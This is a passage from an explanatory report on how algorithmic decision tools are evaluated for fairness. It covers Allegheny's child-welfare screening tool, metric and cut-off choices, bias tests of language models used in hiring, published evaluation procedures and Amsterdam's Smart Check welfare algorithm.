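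The developers had generally reported the tool's performance child by child. Counted that way, most scores went to similar percentages of Black and non-Black families. When the ACLU applied the household rule to the same data, it classified 33% of Black households as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. The data were from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed, so these figures show how the rule would have classified households then, not what screeners later decided.

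Using the highest score makes the label more common in larger families. If 15% of children score 18 or more and siblings' scores are unrelated, a household with one child has a 15% chance of reaching that level and one with three children has a 39% chance. However, the ACLU found that Black households had higher scores on average than other households with the same number of children, so family size does not account for the racial gap.

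The ACLU also retrained the model without some of its inputs. In 27% of Black households and 9% of others, at least one person had been in the juvenile probation system, which could raise the household's score however old the case was. Developers often measure such tools by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen child with the target outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen child without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Without the juvenile probation data, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Among families with a juvenile probation record, the share that the tool labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. Removing records of mental health and addiction services also lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

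The ACLU concludes that using these inputs was a policy choice. The small change in AUC is good evidence that the tool did not need them for overall accuracy. But AUC is an average over all pairs of children, so predictions could get worse for a small group even if AUC barely drops. Removing an input also does not guarantee a smaller racial gap, since other inputs can act as proxies.

### The same tool in the hands of staff

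The county defends the tool mainly by describing how screeners worked without it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) argues that screeners could not review all the available records in time and made inconsistent decisions. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. If "risk" here means the tool's own score, the comparison favours the tool. The department adds that most US child-welfare agencies use manual checklists, which can be less accurate. In California, about 75% of the children whom a similar model ranked in the riskiest 7% later entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group picked using a checklist. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's official web page, says the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it.

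*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared about 80,000 neglect reports from before and after the launch. Before the launch, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. This overall gap fell by 3.3 points after the launch. It narrowed sharply in the first year and then partly widened again, but a reduction of about 6 points among high-risk reports lasted. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points in the researchers' preferred analysis, although this result is significant only at the looser 10% level.

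Screeners also missed fewer serious cases. Dismissed reports that were followed by a child's removal within six months became 22% less common for White children and 11% less common for Black children. This suggests that the gap narrowed partly because more high-risk White families were investigated. Whether those families benefited depends on what the investigations led to.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and still work with the county, so an independent replication would be useful. An earlier evaluation by outside researchers found results in the same direction but had limited statistical power. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a similar tool in Colorado, in which access to the scores reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. Few of the children there were Black, and the estimates were imprecise.

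Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the Allegheny tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than workers made with its help. This is compatible with the finding that the gap shrank after the launch, because the tool can be more unequal than its users and still help them make less unequal decisions than they did before.

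Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool was not designed to work without people. That is a fair defence of Allegheny's current practice, but a county that later cut its screening staff could not rely on results that depended on them. The staff did exercise judgement. In one early study, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations that the tool's score had made mandatory. When a fault displayed some wrong scores, screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones.

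### Ratios, differences and cut-offs

The ACLU's household figures differ by 13 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.65, which would fail under most limits. For a smaller gap, the result can depend on whether the limit applies to the ratio or the difference. The pooled pymetrics ratio, for example, passes the four-fifths rule, but the difference of 5.8 percentage points exceeds a five-point limit.

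The choice between a ratio and a difference matters more as the cut-off moves. Suppose a fraud tool's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with group B's average half a standard deviation above group A's. The office using the tool can set any cut-off.

| Cut-off | Flagged, group A | Flagged, group B | Difference | Ratio | Within 5 points? | Ratio within 0.80 to 1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
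| Very low | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 points | 1.1 | No | Yes |
| Middling | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 points | 1.4 | No | No |
| High | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points | 1.9 | No | No |
| Very high | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 | Yes | No |

Each person's score stays the same from row to row. An office that wanted to pass a fairness test could use a very low cut-off and report the ratio, or use a very high one and report the difference.

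The difference between two groups' rates shows how many more people per hundred are affected in one group, and the ratio shows how many times more likely a member of that group is to be affected. If a flag leads to a home search, a difference of 4.4 points may seem tolerable even though group B faces almost three times the risk. Ratios can also make a small difference look large. If an event affects three people in a million in one group and one in a million in the other, the ratio is 3, but the difference may not deserve much attention. Readers can calculate both measures if the evaluator publishes each group's rate and size.

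The cut-off in an audit may also differ from the one an employer uses. Some pymetrics clients divide recommended applicants into two levels, and others use five tiers. Bommasani and colleagues tested only the line between "recommend" and "do not recommend". An employer that interviews only the top tier may therefore have a larger gap than the study could detect.

### Small samples and many tests

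An evaluator also has to decide how much of a gap could be due to chance. For the first invented job, 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B were selected. Here are the same rates with fewer and more applicants.

| Applicants in each group | Selected, A and B | Ratio | z | Range of true gaps that fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.9 | −22 to 62 points |
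| 100 | 50 and 30 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 7 to 33 points |
| 1,000 | 500 and 300 | 0.60 | 9.1 | 16 to 24 points |

The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true gap in about 95% of samples. The interval is more informative than the label "significant" or "not significant". With ten applicants in each group, the data are consistent with a severe bias against group B, no bias, or a considerable bias in its favour.

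The usual margin-of-error formulas fail when groups are very small. If an employer rejects all five applicants from a group, the measured selection rate and its calculated margin of error are both zero, even though five applicants are too few to establish the true rate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), the paper behind the method in Ferrara's thesis, uses Bayesian estimates for such groups. In the simplest version, the auditor starts by treating every selection rate as equally likely. After five rejections, the plausible range is about 0.4% to 46%. The paper's large-sample test uses the difference between selection rates, so applying the four-fifths rule requires a separate calculation for their ratio.

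Testing many positions, like testing many small groups, also produces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) before correcting for this, and in 82 afterwards. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence to flag each position so that, on average, no more than 5% of those flagged are false alarms.

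The lower figure is better for judging the vendor as a whole. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the uncorrected result may be just as relevant for a single employer, because a regulator can investigate one employer without testing the others. A rejected applicant also has little reason to accept weaker protection just because researchers tested 771 other positions at the same time.

### One model, 28 evaluations

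An evaluator can get a wide range of results by combining these choices. Meding and Hagendorff showed that a dishonest developer could hide bias by picking a convenient metric. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) showed that a developer could do this without changing the metric. They used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list the plausible options at each step, run the analysis under every combination, and compare all the results.

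The researchers tested a model that predicts which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. Nine decisions about building it, such as which inputs to leave out and whether to group ages into bands, gave 61,440 combinations. For each one, the researchers measured the racial gaps in true positive rates and in false positive rates, and took the larger gap as the score, from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the worst possible). The models' scores covered that entire range, and fairness was only weakly related to accuracy. The most influential decision was how to divide the data between training and testing.

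Simson and colleagues then left each model alone and varied only the evaluation, in 28 ways:

- They compared White people with everyone else, or took the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups.
- They kept the smallest groups or dropped them.
- They used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens.

For 94.5% of the models, the result changed by at least 0.9. One model with typical variation scored 0.64 under one evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under another.

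Those figures probably exaggerate how much competent auditors would disagree. The smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the data, so a few people can push its error rate to 0% or 100%. Some of the options are also hard to defend. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping small groups, and evaluating fairness in Los Angeles is different from evaluating it in the whole population. But the figures are a fair indication of how far a dishonest evaluator could skew the result if nobody asked about the alternatives.

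*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* showed with the bank data that comparisons between models have the same weakness. A buyer who chooses a model from a published ranking might therefore pick one that is among the least fair for her own customers.

Reporting can be selective even when every figure is accurate. Using the pymetrics data, a vendor could truthfully advertise a ratio of 0.90, and a critic could truthfully report that almost a third of Black applicants had applied for a position with adverse impact on them. Selective reporting can also happen in good faith, since an analyst who tries several groupings and stops at the first reassuring one may sincerely believe the result.

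A multiverse analysis makes such choices visible, and it need not take much computation. Simson and colleagues identified the most important decisions about building the model from only 1% of their results. However, an evaluator chooses which options to include and can pad the list with favourable ones. The share of analyses that a tool passes therefore means little until readers have judged whether each option makes sense.

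### Language models as recruiters

Researchers testing language models in hiring must also choose what to tell the model. They usually give it pairs of applications that differ only in a name suggesting a particular race or sex. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports such a test on 14 models, with more than 24,000 pairs for each. An earlier generation had favoured White applicants, but every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by between 0.37 and 3.01 percentage points. The newer models also favoured women or showed no gap, whereas the older GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men by 1.92 points.

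With so many pairs, even a gap of 0.37 points can be statistically significant, but all of these gaps would fall within a five-point limit. An auditor who tested only for bias against Black applicants or women would miss the newer pattern.

Gaps between groups can grow when the test looks more like real recruitment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in earlier, plainer tests, failed once they added realistic details such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates were then as high as 12%, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The instruction to be selective works like a higher cut-off and may explain part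 of the change, because a model that accepts nearly everybody has little room to treat groups differently.

The result also depends on what the CVs are compared with. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to identical CVs without them. One model rated a finance CV higher with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. Another rated an underqualified CV lower with a name from any of the three groups. A test that compared only the three groups with one another could miss both effects. The direction of the effect also varied with the model and the CV, so a test of one CV for one job would be weak evidence about the next vacancy.

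Finally, an employer needs to know what recruiters do with the model's advice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated model that favoured some races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Allegheny's supervisors were more willing to disagree with their tool. An employer can't assume its recruiters will correct a biased model unless it has compared their decisions with and without the model's advice. It would need to repeat the comparison when the supplier replaces the model.

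## Procedures proposed for evaluating a tool before and during use

An evaluator who chooses the groups, the pooling and the cut-off after seeing the data can reach almost any verdict. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers have published procedures for making these choices earlier and in writing, and for continuing to check the tool once it is in use. Most of these procedures are voluntary. They are more alike than their different terms make them look, but they leave the hardest decisions, such as how large a gap between groups to tolerate, to the organisation that wants to use the tool.

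### The American framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF 1.0) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is a common starting point. It groups risk management under four headings. "Govern" covers who is responsible for a tool. "Map" covers its purpose, its users and the people it could affect, and leads to an initial decision about whether to build or buy it. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results, which can include switching the tool off.

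An organisation should consider methods that don't use AI, and should test a tool in conditions similar to those in which staff will use it. It should involve assessors who did not build the tool, and write down any risks it can't measure. Several of these steps correspond to problems that have come up in real evaluations.

NIST gives more specific advice on fairness in an online companion called the Playbook. It advises evaluators to list the possible harms and the groups that might suffer them, including combinations of groups. Evaluators should use a standard metric if one is appropriate, along with others developed with the affected communities. They should also decide what difference between groups is acceptable and what they will do if the tool exceeds it. The Playbook lists demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity but gives no method for choosing among them, so the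 manager and the applicant could both follow it and still disagree about the benefits office.

A tool can produce equal pass rates across groups and still unfairly exclude an individual. Suppose disabled applicants pass an employer's timed typing test as often as everyone else. The test may still shut out an applicant with a hand tremor who could do the job well with dictation software. NIST's 2022 report on bias points out that US disability law often treats this as a separate wrong, called screening out, and that closing the gap between groups won't necessarily prevent it. An evaluator therefore also needs to ask whether individuals can get an adjustment.

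NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to a notice on the web edition, and the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The notice doesn't mention fairness testing, so those parts may remain. Federal agencies must also follow an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which requires them to test "high-impact" AI before launch, assess its impact, monitor it and offer a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using a tool that doesn't comply, unless they grant a waiver.

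### European, British and international procedures

Utrecht University wrote the *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2021) for the Dutch government, which commissioned it. A team of managers, lawyers and data scientists works through four sets of questions: why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and model it will use, how staff will use the output, and which fundamental rights the algorithm could affect. For each right, the team considers how serious the interference is and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. A fraud team might find, for example, that a clearer claim form would prevent as many errors as an algorithm would catch.

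The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to carry out a similar assessment for many of the high-risk tools they use. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act encourages organisations to involve affected groups only "where appropriate".

In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission advises public bodies to consider equality before they decide to use a tool and to keep monitoring its effects. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, covers fairness from the first framing of the problem to the tool's retirement, and is under review after a change in the law in 2025. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had never checked its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not release the police from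 their duty.

International standards bodies have focused on technical methods. A 2021 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission lists sources of bias and common fairness metrics. ISO's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) adds methods for reducing bias at each stage of a tool's life. The proposal for that document, as recorded in the AI Standards Hub database, describes these methods as "agnostic of context". This makes them widely usable, but a developer can't learn from them whether two groups should be tested for diabetes at the same rate. ISO charges 135 Swiss francs for the document, which is little for a company but could deter a claimant who wants to know whether an office followed it.

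STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations on health data published in December 2024, contains some of the best advice on choosing groups. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to it. Eighteen of the recommendations cover documenting datasets, and 11 cover using them. Under the recommendations, developers should decide in advance which groups are at risk of worse results in the tool's intended use, then report how well the tool works for each. For example, developers of a tool that relied on pulse oximeters would need results by skin colour, for which recorded race is a poor substitute.

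### Validity before fairness

Coston and colleagues sketch a protocol that starts earlier, with whether a prediction could help at all. They ask an agency to imagine an oracle that could answer any question about the future. A child-welfare agency might ask it whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then compares that question with the outcomes it has on record.

One candidate outcome is whether somebody reports the family again. The agency has this outcome for every child, but people may report a family where no harm has occurred, and they report poor families and families of colour more often at the same level of risk. Another candidate is removal from home, which the agency sees only after an investigation. Neither outcome is the answer to the oracle question, and the agency has to explain for which families the recorded outcome is likely to differ most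 from that answer.

The protocol also compares the people in the data with the people the tool will score. In a hypothetical example, a state trains a tool on calls from 2015 to 2020, but in 2019 it began requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected neglect. Many later calls would not have been made under the old rules. Measuring disparities in the wrong population can also hide unfairness. Coston and colleagues cite an earlier study of lending in which the disparities among people who had received loans notably understated those among all applicants.

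They criticise ordinary checklists for asking only whether a team has completed every step before release. They call this "deploy by default" because it treats launch as the natural end of the process, which may encourage people to dismiss concerns. They ask instead whether a model is appropriate in a given setting, and they treat "no" as an ordinary answer. The protocol was only an outline in 2022. Several of the same researchers later developed a fuller set of questions, *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), with four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups.

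### Steps the procedures share

No single procedure covers all of these steps equally well. The middle column lists a good source for each step, and the last column lists a problem the step could reveal.

| Step | A good source | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the decision and the alternatives to a tool | The Dutch assessment | A clearer form would work as well |
| Justify the target outcome | Coston and colleagues | The tool predicts cost, not illness |
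| Choose groups from law and local history | STANDING Together | A US-style audit in India omits caste |
| Choose metrics and limits, with reasons, before seeing results | The insurance-pricing protocol | An office reports only the metric it passes |
| Test at the level where someone makes the decision | US employment guidelines | An average hides gaps in particular jobs |
| Report uncertainty | Ferrara | A group of 50 is too small to show a gap |
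| Compare the tool with current practice | Coston and colleagues | Staff make more mistakes than the tool, or fewer |
| Consult the people affected | NIST | A "minor" check leaves someone without rent money |
| Monitor results and hear appeals | NIST | The applicants change after launch |
| Set conditions for stopping | NIST | Nobody has the authority to switch the tool off |

The order of the steps matters more than NIST's flexible approach suggests. An evaluator can't justify a metric before knowing whether a flag is a burden or a benefit, or judge the results without knowing what staff would have done without the tool. Consultation is the exception because it is useful at every stage. If it happens only at the end, claimants can object to a tool but have little chance of changing its purpose.

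### Disagreements and gaps

The procedures differ most over how much power affected people should have. NIST's framework recommends consulting affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets the organisation decide whether consultation is needed. The Playbook is firmer and recommends engaging with them directly. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to be able to influence a tool's objective before launch. None gives claimants a veto. A veto would be hard to defend for a tax-fraud tool, but consultation without power can easily become a formality.

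A council that buys a tool may also be unable to carry out half of these steps if the supplier withholds the model and test data. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public contracts guarantee independent testing, change logs and incident reports, and let the buyer switch suppliers without losing essential data. Ferrara describes a partial remedy for auditors who have only the inputs, the protected attributes and the tool's final ranking. The method checks whether group membership is still related to people's positions in the ranking after accounting for the inputs. It can uncover a hidden disparity, but someone still has to judge whether those inputs were legitimate.

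The proposed procedures also give evaluators little guidance on inconclusive results. Suppose the limit is a gap of five percentage points in false positive rates, and an office the size of the invented one has rates of around 10%. The margin of error on the gap is then three to four points. A measured gap below about two points would be good evidence that the true gap is within the limit, and one above about nine would be good evidence that it isn't. For anything in between, an evaluator who requires proof of unfairness will pass the tool, while one who requires proof of fairness will fail it. Requiring proof of fairness seems better for tools that can stop someone's income, though small offices would then have to collect data for longer.

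### Evaluating the benefits office

Suppose group B in the benefits office consists of people who moved to the country as adults, and a court has criticised the office for delaying their payments without good reason. Staff currently choose which claims to check. The office is considering using the tool to choose instead, and it writes down its metrics and limits before the test.

For one month, staff pick the 600 claims they would normally check, and the tool separately picks 600. The office then checks all 2,000 claims.

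| | Staff, group A | Staff, group B | Tool, group A | Tool, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors that were picked | 80 of 200 (40%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Sound claims that were picked | 120 of 800 (15%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 600 (26.7%) |

The tool finds 60 more errors than staff do and picks 60 fewer sound claims. In both groups, people with sound claims are better off with the tool. But its false positive rates for the two groups differ by 16.7 points, far above the office's limit of five, so it fails.

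The staff also exceed the limit, with a gap of 15 points. If the office applied its limit only to the tool, it would reject the tool and keep a process that is worse for honest applicants in both groups. A decision about whether to use a tool therefore has to include an evaluation of the process that would be used if the tool were rejected.

If the office kept paying people while it checked their claims, a wrong flag would do less harm, and equal precision might be a reasonable main metric. But the tool already passes on precision, so switching to that metric now would look like the selective reporting the procedure is meant to prevent. The office can make the change honestly by writing new rules, giving its reasons, and testing the tool on new claims. Its record might look like this:

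| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which 600 of 2,000 monthly claims to check. A check delays payment by up to three weeks. |
| Alternatives | Staff selection, random checks, a clearer claim form. |
| Target outcome | An overpayment above £50, confirmed by a second officer who doesn't know who picked the claim. |
| Groups | Migration history, because of the court's criticism. Also age, sex and disability. Too few people answered the disability question to test it. |
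| Main metric | False positive rate, because delays harm people with sound claims. The office also reports true positive rates and precision. |
| Limits, set before the test | A gap of at most 5 points, and no group worse off than under staff selection. |
| Result for migration history | Tool: 10% and 26.7%, a gap of 16.7 points (95% confidence interval 13 to 21). Staff: 15% and 30%. |
| Consultation | Two claimants' groups asked the office to keep paying people during checks. |
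| Disagreement | The claims manager would launch the tool now, because it picks fewer sound claims in both groups. |
| Outcome | The office rejects the tool under these rules. Staff selection also fails, so the office will pay people during checks from next month and test both methods again on new claims. |
| Monitoring after any launch | Staff check 100 unflagged claims a month, chosen at random. The office publishes results by group every quarter. |
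| Stopping rule | The director suspends the tool if a quarter's results show a gap clearly above the limit. |
| Appeals | Claimants can ask why the office checked them and have another officer review the decision. |

The claims manager has a reasonable case, because the extra month of staff selection will put about 60 more people with sound claims through a check than the tool would have. A claimant or councillor who reads the record can see what the office gave up and who objected, though the record doesn't resolve the argument.

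### Evidence on whether the procedures help

NIST left it to future work to test whether its framework improves anything. Most available research covers individual parts, such as toolkits, documents and audits, and much of it consists of interviews.

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) reports interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They had trouble choosing metrics, deciding which groups to compare and finding suitable data, and they had little contact with the people their systems affected. Business priorities also pushed them to focus on the groups that mattered most to paying customers. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of the study notes that practitioners may misuse or ignore tools that don't fit their routines and incentives. Better instructions won't fix this if managers reward staff for launching on time.

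Software toolkits make the calculations easier but can give a false sense of certainty. In 2021, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jat Singh found large gaps between what practitioners needed and what open-source fairness toolkits offered. One practitioner complained that the toolkits "make everything look clear-cut". A package that calculates a ratio doesn't help its user decide whether the recorded outcome means anything.

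Documentation seems to help people notice problems. In a 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical flaws and asked them to think aloud while they worked on it. Eleven also got a datasheet, a standard description of where a dataset came from and what is in it. The engineers with a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. However, the sample was small, and it is easier to notice a problem in an exercise than to delay a product because of it.

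Public audits have sometimes changed products. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the software again, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. The comparison suggests that publicity led the named companies to improve their software, although two companies are a small comparison group. The problem was unusually easy to fix, because making the software more accurate for darker-skinned women did not make it worse for anyone else. A benefits office that can carry out only a limited number of checks can rarely improve results for one group without worsening them for another.

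Mandatory audits and disclosure have a weaker record. In 2024, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of algorithm auditing about New York City's hiring law. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, partly because its definitions were vague and auditors struggled to get data. In Britain, a parliamentary committee found that departments had published only 33 records in the government's register of algorithms by January 2025, although publication had become mandatory for central government.

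This evidence shows that writing things down helps, and that outside scrutiny can help when the auditor has data and the results are public. There is little evidence that a complete procedure leads to fairer treatment, so Amsterdam's welfare pilot, a rare case in which a city followed most of the steps, has attracted much attention.

### Audits that begin after the objective is fixed

Suppose a government decides to stop the benefits of anyone who misses two appointments, and an agency buys a tool that predicts who will miss them. An auditor finds equal error rates across groups, good data and proper documentation. The tool passes the audit, which the minister then cites when people complain that the policy punishes those who can't afford the bus fare.

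Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for a process in which officials turn a political choice into a technical target, an auditor checks the tool against that target, and the audit gives the choice authority when it is presented to the public. This can happen without anyone intending it. They propose adding a "power test" to existing assessments to examine who chose the objective, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They would also count the burdens that a tool shifts onto other people. If an agency saves £1 million in staff time but claimants spend thousands of hours collecting documents, the £1 million overstates the gain in efficiency.

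Defenders of existing procedures can reply that most of the better ones already begin with the objective, and that the fault lies with organisations that skip to the measurements. NIST has its go/no-go decision, and the Dutch assessment starts with why the organisation wants an algorithm. The defenders are partly right, but an organisation can easily skip a voluntary step, and the person who answers the question about purpose often works for the person who chose that purpose.

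A late audit can also expose a bad objective. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the care-management tool did, but only because the researchers had patients' medical records as well as their costs. Late auditors therefore need data on outcomes other than the one the tool predicts, and permission to question the target.

An auditor who fails every tool that applies a harsh benefits rule lawfully chosen by a parliament is making policy without a mandate. Refusing to test such tools would deprive claimants of evidence that the rule also burdens some groups more than others. The auditor can instead publish separate findings on how the tool performs and on the objections to its objective, so that a minister can't present the tool's performance as an answer to those objections.

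## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam began designing a decision tool for welfare applications in 2019, the year a Dutch childcare benefits scandal came to light. The tax office had accused parents of fraud, sometimes over a mistake as small as an unsigned form, and ordered them to repay the benefits. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, reports that officials knowingly risked pursuing law-abiding parents. The cabinet resigned a month after the report appeared. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms, puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

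Nationality was part of the scandal. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports that the privacy regulator fined the tax office for recording people's second nationality and using it to decide whom to investigate. The office also used this information for automatic classification in its risk system, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. An Amsterdam tool that wrongly flagged migrants as suspect would have repeated the injustice on a smaller scale.

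Until 2007, Amsterdam sent someone to the home of every welfare applicant. It also used, and later dropped, a scorecard that counted gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors.

### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each new welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its new tool, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people, and flag a larger share of them correctly. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

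Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with obvious proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so staff could see what raised a person's score.

The tool flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

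The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare. The model therefore learned from a group in which problems were far more common than among ordinary applicants.

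### An equal share of wrongful investigations

The city's main fairness metric was the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Unjustified investigations can be frightening, and the city wanted no group to bear more than its share of them. It considered equal precision but thought this had more to do with efficiency than with the effect on vulnerable people.

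The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which divides by only the people with nothing wrong in their applications:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Lighthouse Reports published figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model. The true positive rates below follow from the other numbers.

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
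|---|---|---|---|
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% | 1.33 |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% | 1.10 |

Under the limits that DWP used for its Advances model (0.80 to 1.25), this version passes on precision and fails on everything else. Precision even suggests a slight bias in the other direction, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. (The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. Those base rates look more like the training data than everyday applications, so the percentages don't show an ordinary applicant's chance of a flag.)

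The city's metric also allows more inequality than it seems to. Suppose the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, with the same base rates. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. If the concern is harm to people investigated without cause, the false positive rate seems a better measure. But the share is easier to calculate, because a city has to check only the people it flagged.

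### The first test and the caseworkers

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

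The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before launching a tool. Caseworkers showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Without this comparison, the city could have assumed its existing process was neutral.

Like DWP's refusals, both sets of results depend on staff judgement. If investigators were quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, the caseworkers and the model would both have seemed to treat migrants more fairly than they did.

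### Reweighting the training data

To fix the gap by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. The example below shows the usual method with 1,000 invented cases.

1. The developer sorts the cases into four cells by nationality and label.
2. For each cell, the developer calculates how many cases it would contain if nationality and label were unrelated.
3. Dividing that number by the actual number gives the weight for every case in the cell.
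4. The developer trains the model again, and a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 now counts for 1.25 mistakes.

| Cell | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

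Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. After weighting, both figures were 50%. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

The method reduces the influence of proxy variables. Suppose non-Western applicants more often have several registered addresses. In the original data, the number of addresses helps to predict the label partly because it correlates with nationality. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the number of addresses loses that part of its predictive value. The developer needs the nationality of people in the training data, but the finished tool doesn't need it for new applicants.

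Reweighting is a good remedy if past investigators labelled migrants unfairly, but it makes the predictions less accurate if migrants' applications really did contain more errors, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch. The city couldn't tell from its records which was true. Reweighting also doesn't directly equalise wrong flags between groups, so the city had to test the model again.

In the second test, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationals were now almost the same. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed scrutiny. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, a bias the city hadn't tested for, and this gap widened.

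A model with better information can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed whenever base rates differ. Reweighting added no information to Amsterdam's model, so a trade-off was likely.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city could have tested some of these combinations, though the smallest groups would have had too few people to provide much information.

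### The live pilot

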